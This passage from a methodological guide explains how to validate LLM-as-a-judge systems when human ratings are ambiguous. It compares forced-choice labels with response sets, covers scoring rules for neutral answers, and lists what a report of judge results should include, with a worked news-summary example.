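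Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forced choice, the usual way of collecting labels, hides such cases. A person who finds two answers reasonable has to pick one, and the label doesn't show that the other was acceptable. Suppose ten people read the summary that says the owner "plans" to close the second plant, and seven choose "supported" while three choose "unsupported". The labels would be the same whether the seven think "unsupported" is wrong or all ten would accept either answer and most lean towards "supported".

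Alternatively, people can be asked to mark every answer they find reasonable, which gives a "response set". The judge can do the same over several runs. The shares below can add up to more than 100% because one person can accept both answers.

| | Accept "unsupported" | Accept "supported" | Usual forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 80% | Supported |
| Judge P | 70% | 80% | Unsupported |
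| Judge Q | 0% | 100% | Supported |

Q agrees with people on the forced choice and P doesn't. But P's shares reflect the ambiguity much as people's do, and its forced choice differs only because it breaks the tie the other way. Q's shares miss the ambiguity, and the sum of their squared differences from people's shares is 0.40, compared with 0.01 for P. If the company holds back any summary that at least half of its readers could reasonably call unsupported, P leads to the right decision and Q to the wrong one.

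Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. When forced to choose one option, people and models resolved ambiguous items differently, which could heavily bias the comparison between them. The judges that the standard method selected performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

That figure is the worst result, not a typical one. It also depends on an assumption about how often a person who chose one answer would have accepted another. The researchers had to assume this share, and varied it, because the existing human labels were forced choices. They got the judges' response sets by asking the judges. The case for collecting response sets is therefore strong for questions on which people often disagree, such as toxicity, and weak for questions such as whether two closing dates match.

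One of the tasks involves both ambiguous labels and the problem of scoring neutral answers. People had rated online comments as "very toxic", "toxic" or a third option that covered both "no" and "unsure". Treating the third option as negative counts every "unsure" as a "no", and nobody can correct this later because the two answers were never recorded separately. If a judge flags such a comment, the flag counts as a false alarm even if the person was unsure. A judge choosing between "toxic" and "not toxic" is also answering a slightly different question from the one those people answered.

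The easiest remedy is a clear instruction for doubtful cases, such as a defined "maybe" option or a rule that a mild overstatement doesn't count. If the company can't write one, it can collect response sets, in which people mark every reasonable answer. This takes them longer, so it may be practical only for a sample. If the company already has many forced-choice labels, it can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use them to estimate how often a second answer would also have been acceptable in the rest.

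For the final measurement, the company can calculate recall and the false positive rate on the settled summaries, and report separately how the judge answered the summaries for which people accepted both answers. A neutral answer on a summary in this second group is correct, however the scoring rule later counts it.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the result under a different scoring rule. That takes:

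- the judge model, its version and the date of the run
- the full prompt, with the options word for word and in the order in which they appeared
- the scoring rule for every answer, and whether the team fixed it before seeing the results
- the number of items with each answer, with separate counts for neutral and unreadable ones
- the observed rate with neutral counted as negative and as positive
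- recall and the false positive rate under both scorings, with intervals and the number of labels behind them
- any corrected rate, with the method and the population from which the labels came
- who made the reference labels, how often they agreed and how many items stayed in dispute.

A comparison between models should include all the counts and error rates for each model separately. Unreadable answers should be treated the same way as neutral ones. If 15 in 1,000 answers are unreadable, they could move the rate by up to 1.5 points, which matters when two models are only a point apart.

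The news company could fit its main result into a short note:

> The judge answered "yes" for 129 of 1,000 summaries, "neutral" for 242 and "no" for 629. It gave no unreadable answers. The rate of unsupported claims is 12.9% if neutral counts as negative, the rule we fixed in advance, and 37.1% if it counts as positive. Two editors labelled 100 summaries from each of the three answer groups. From their labels, we estimate the true rate at 9.9%, with a 95% interval from 7.4% to 12.4%.
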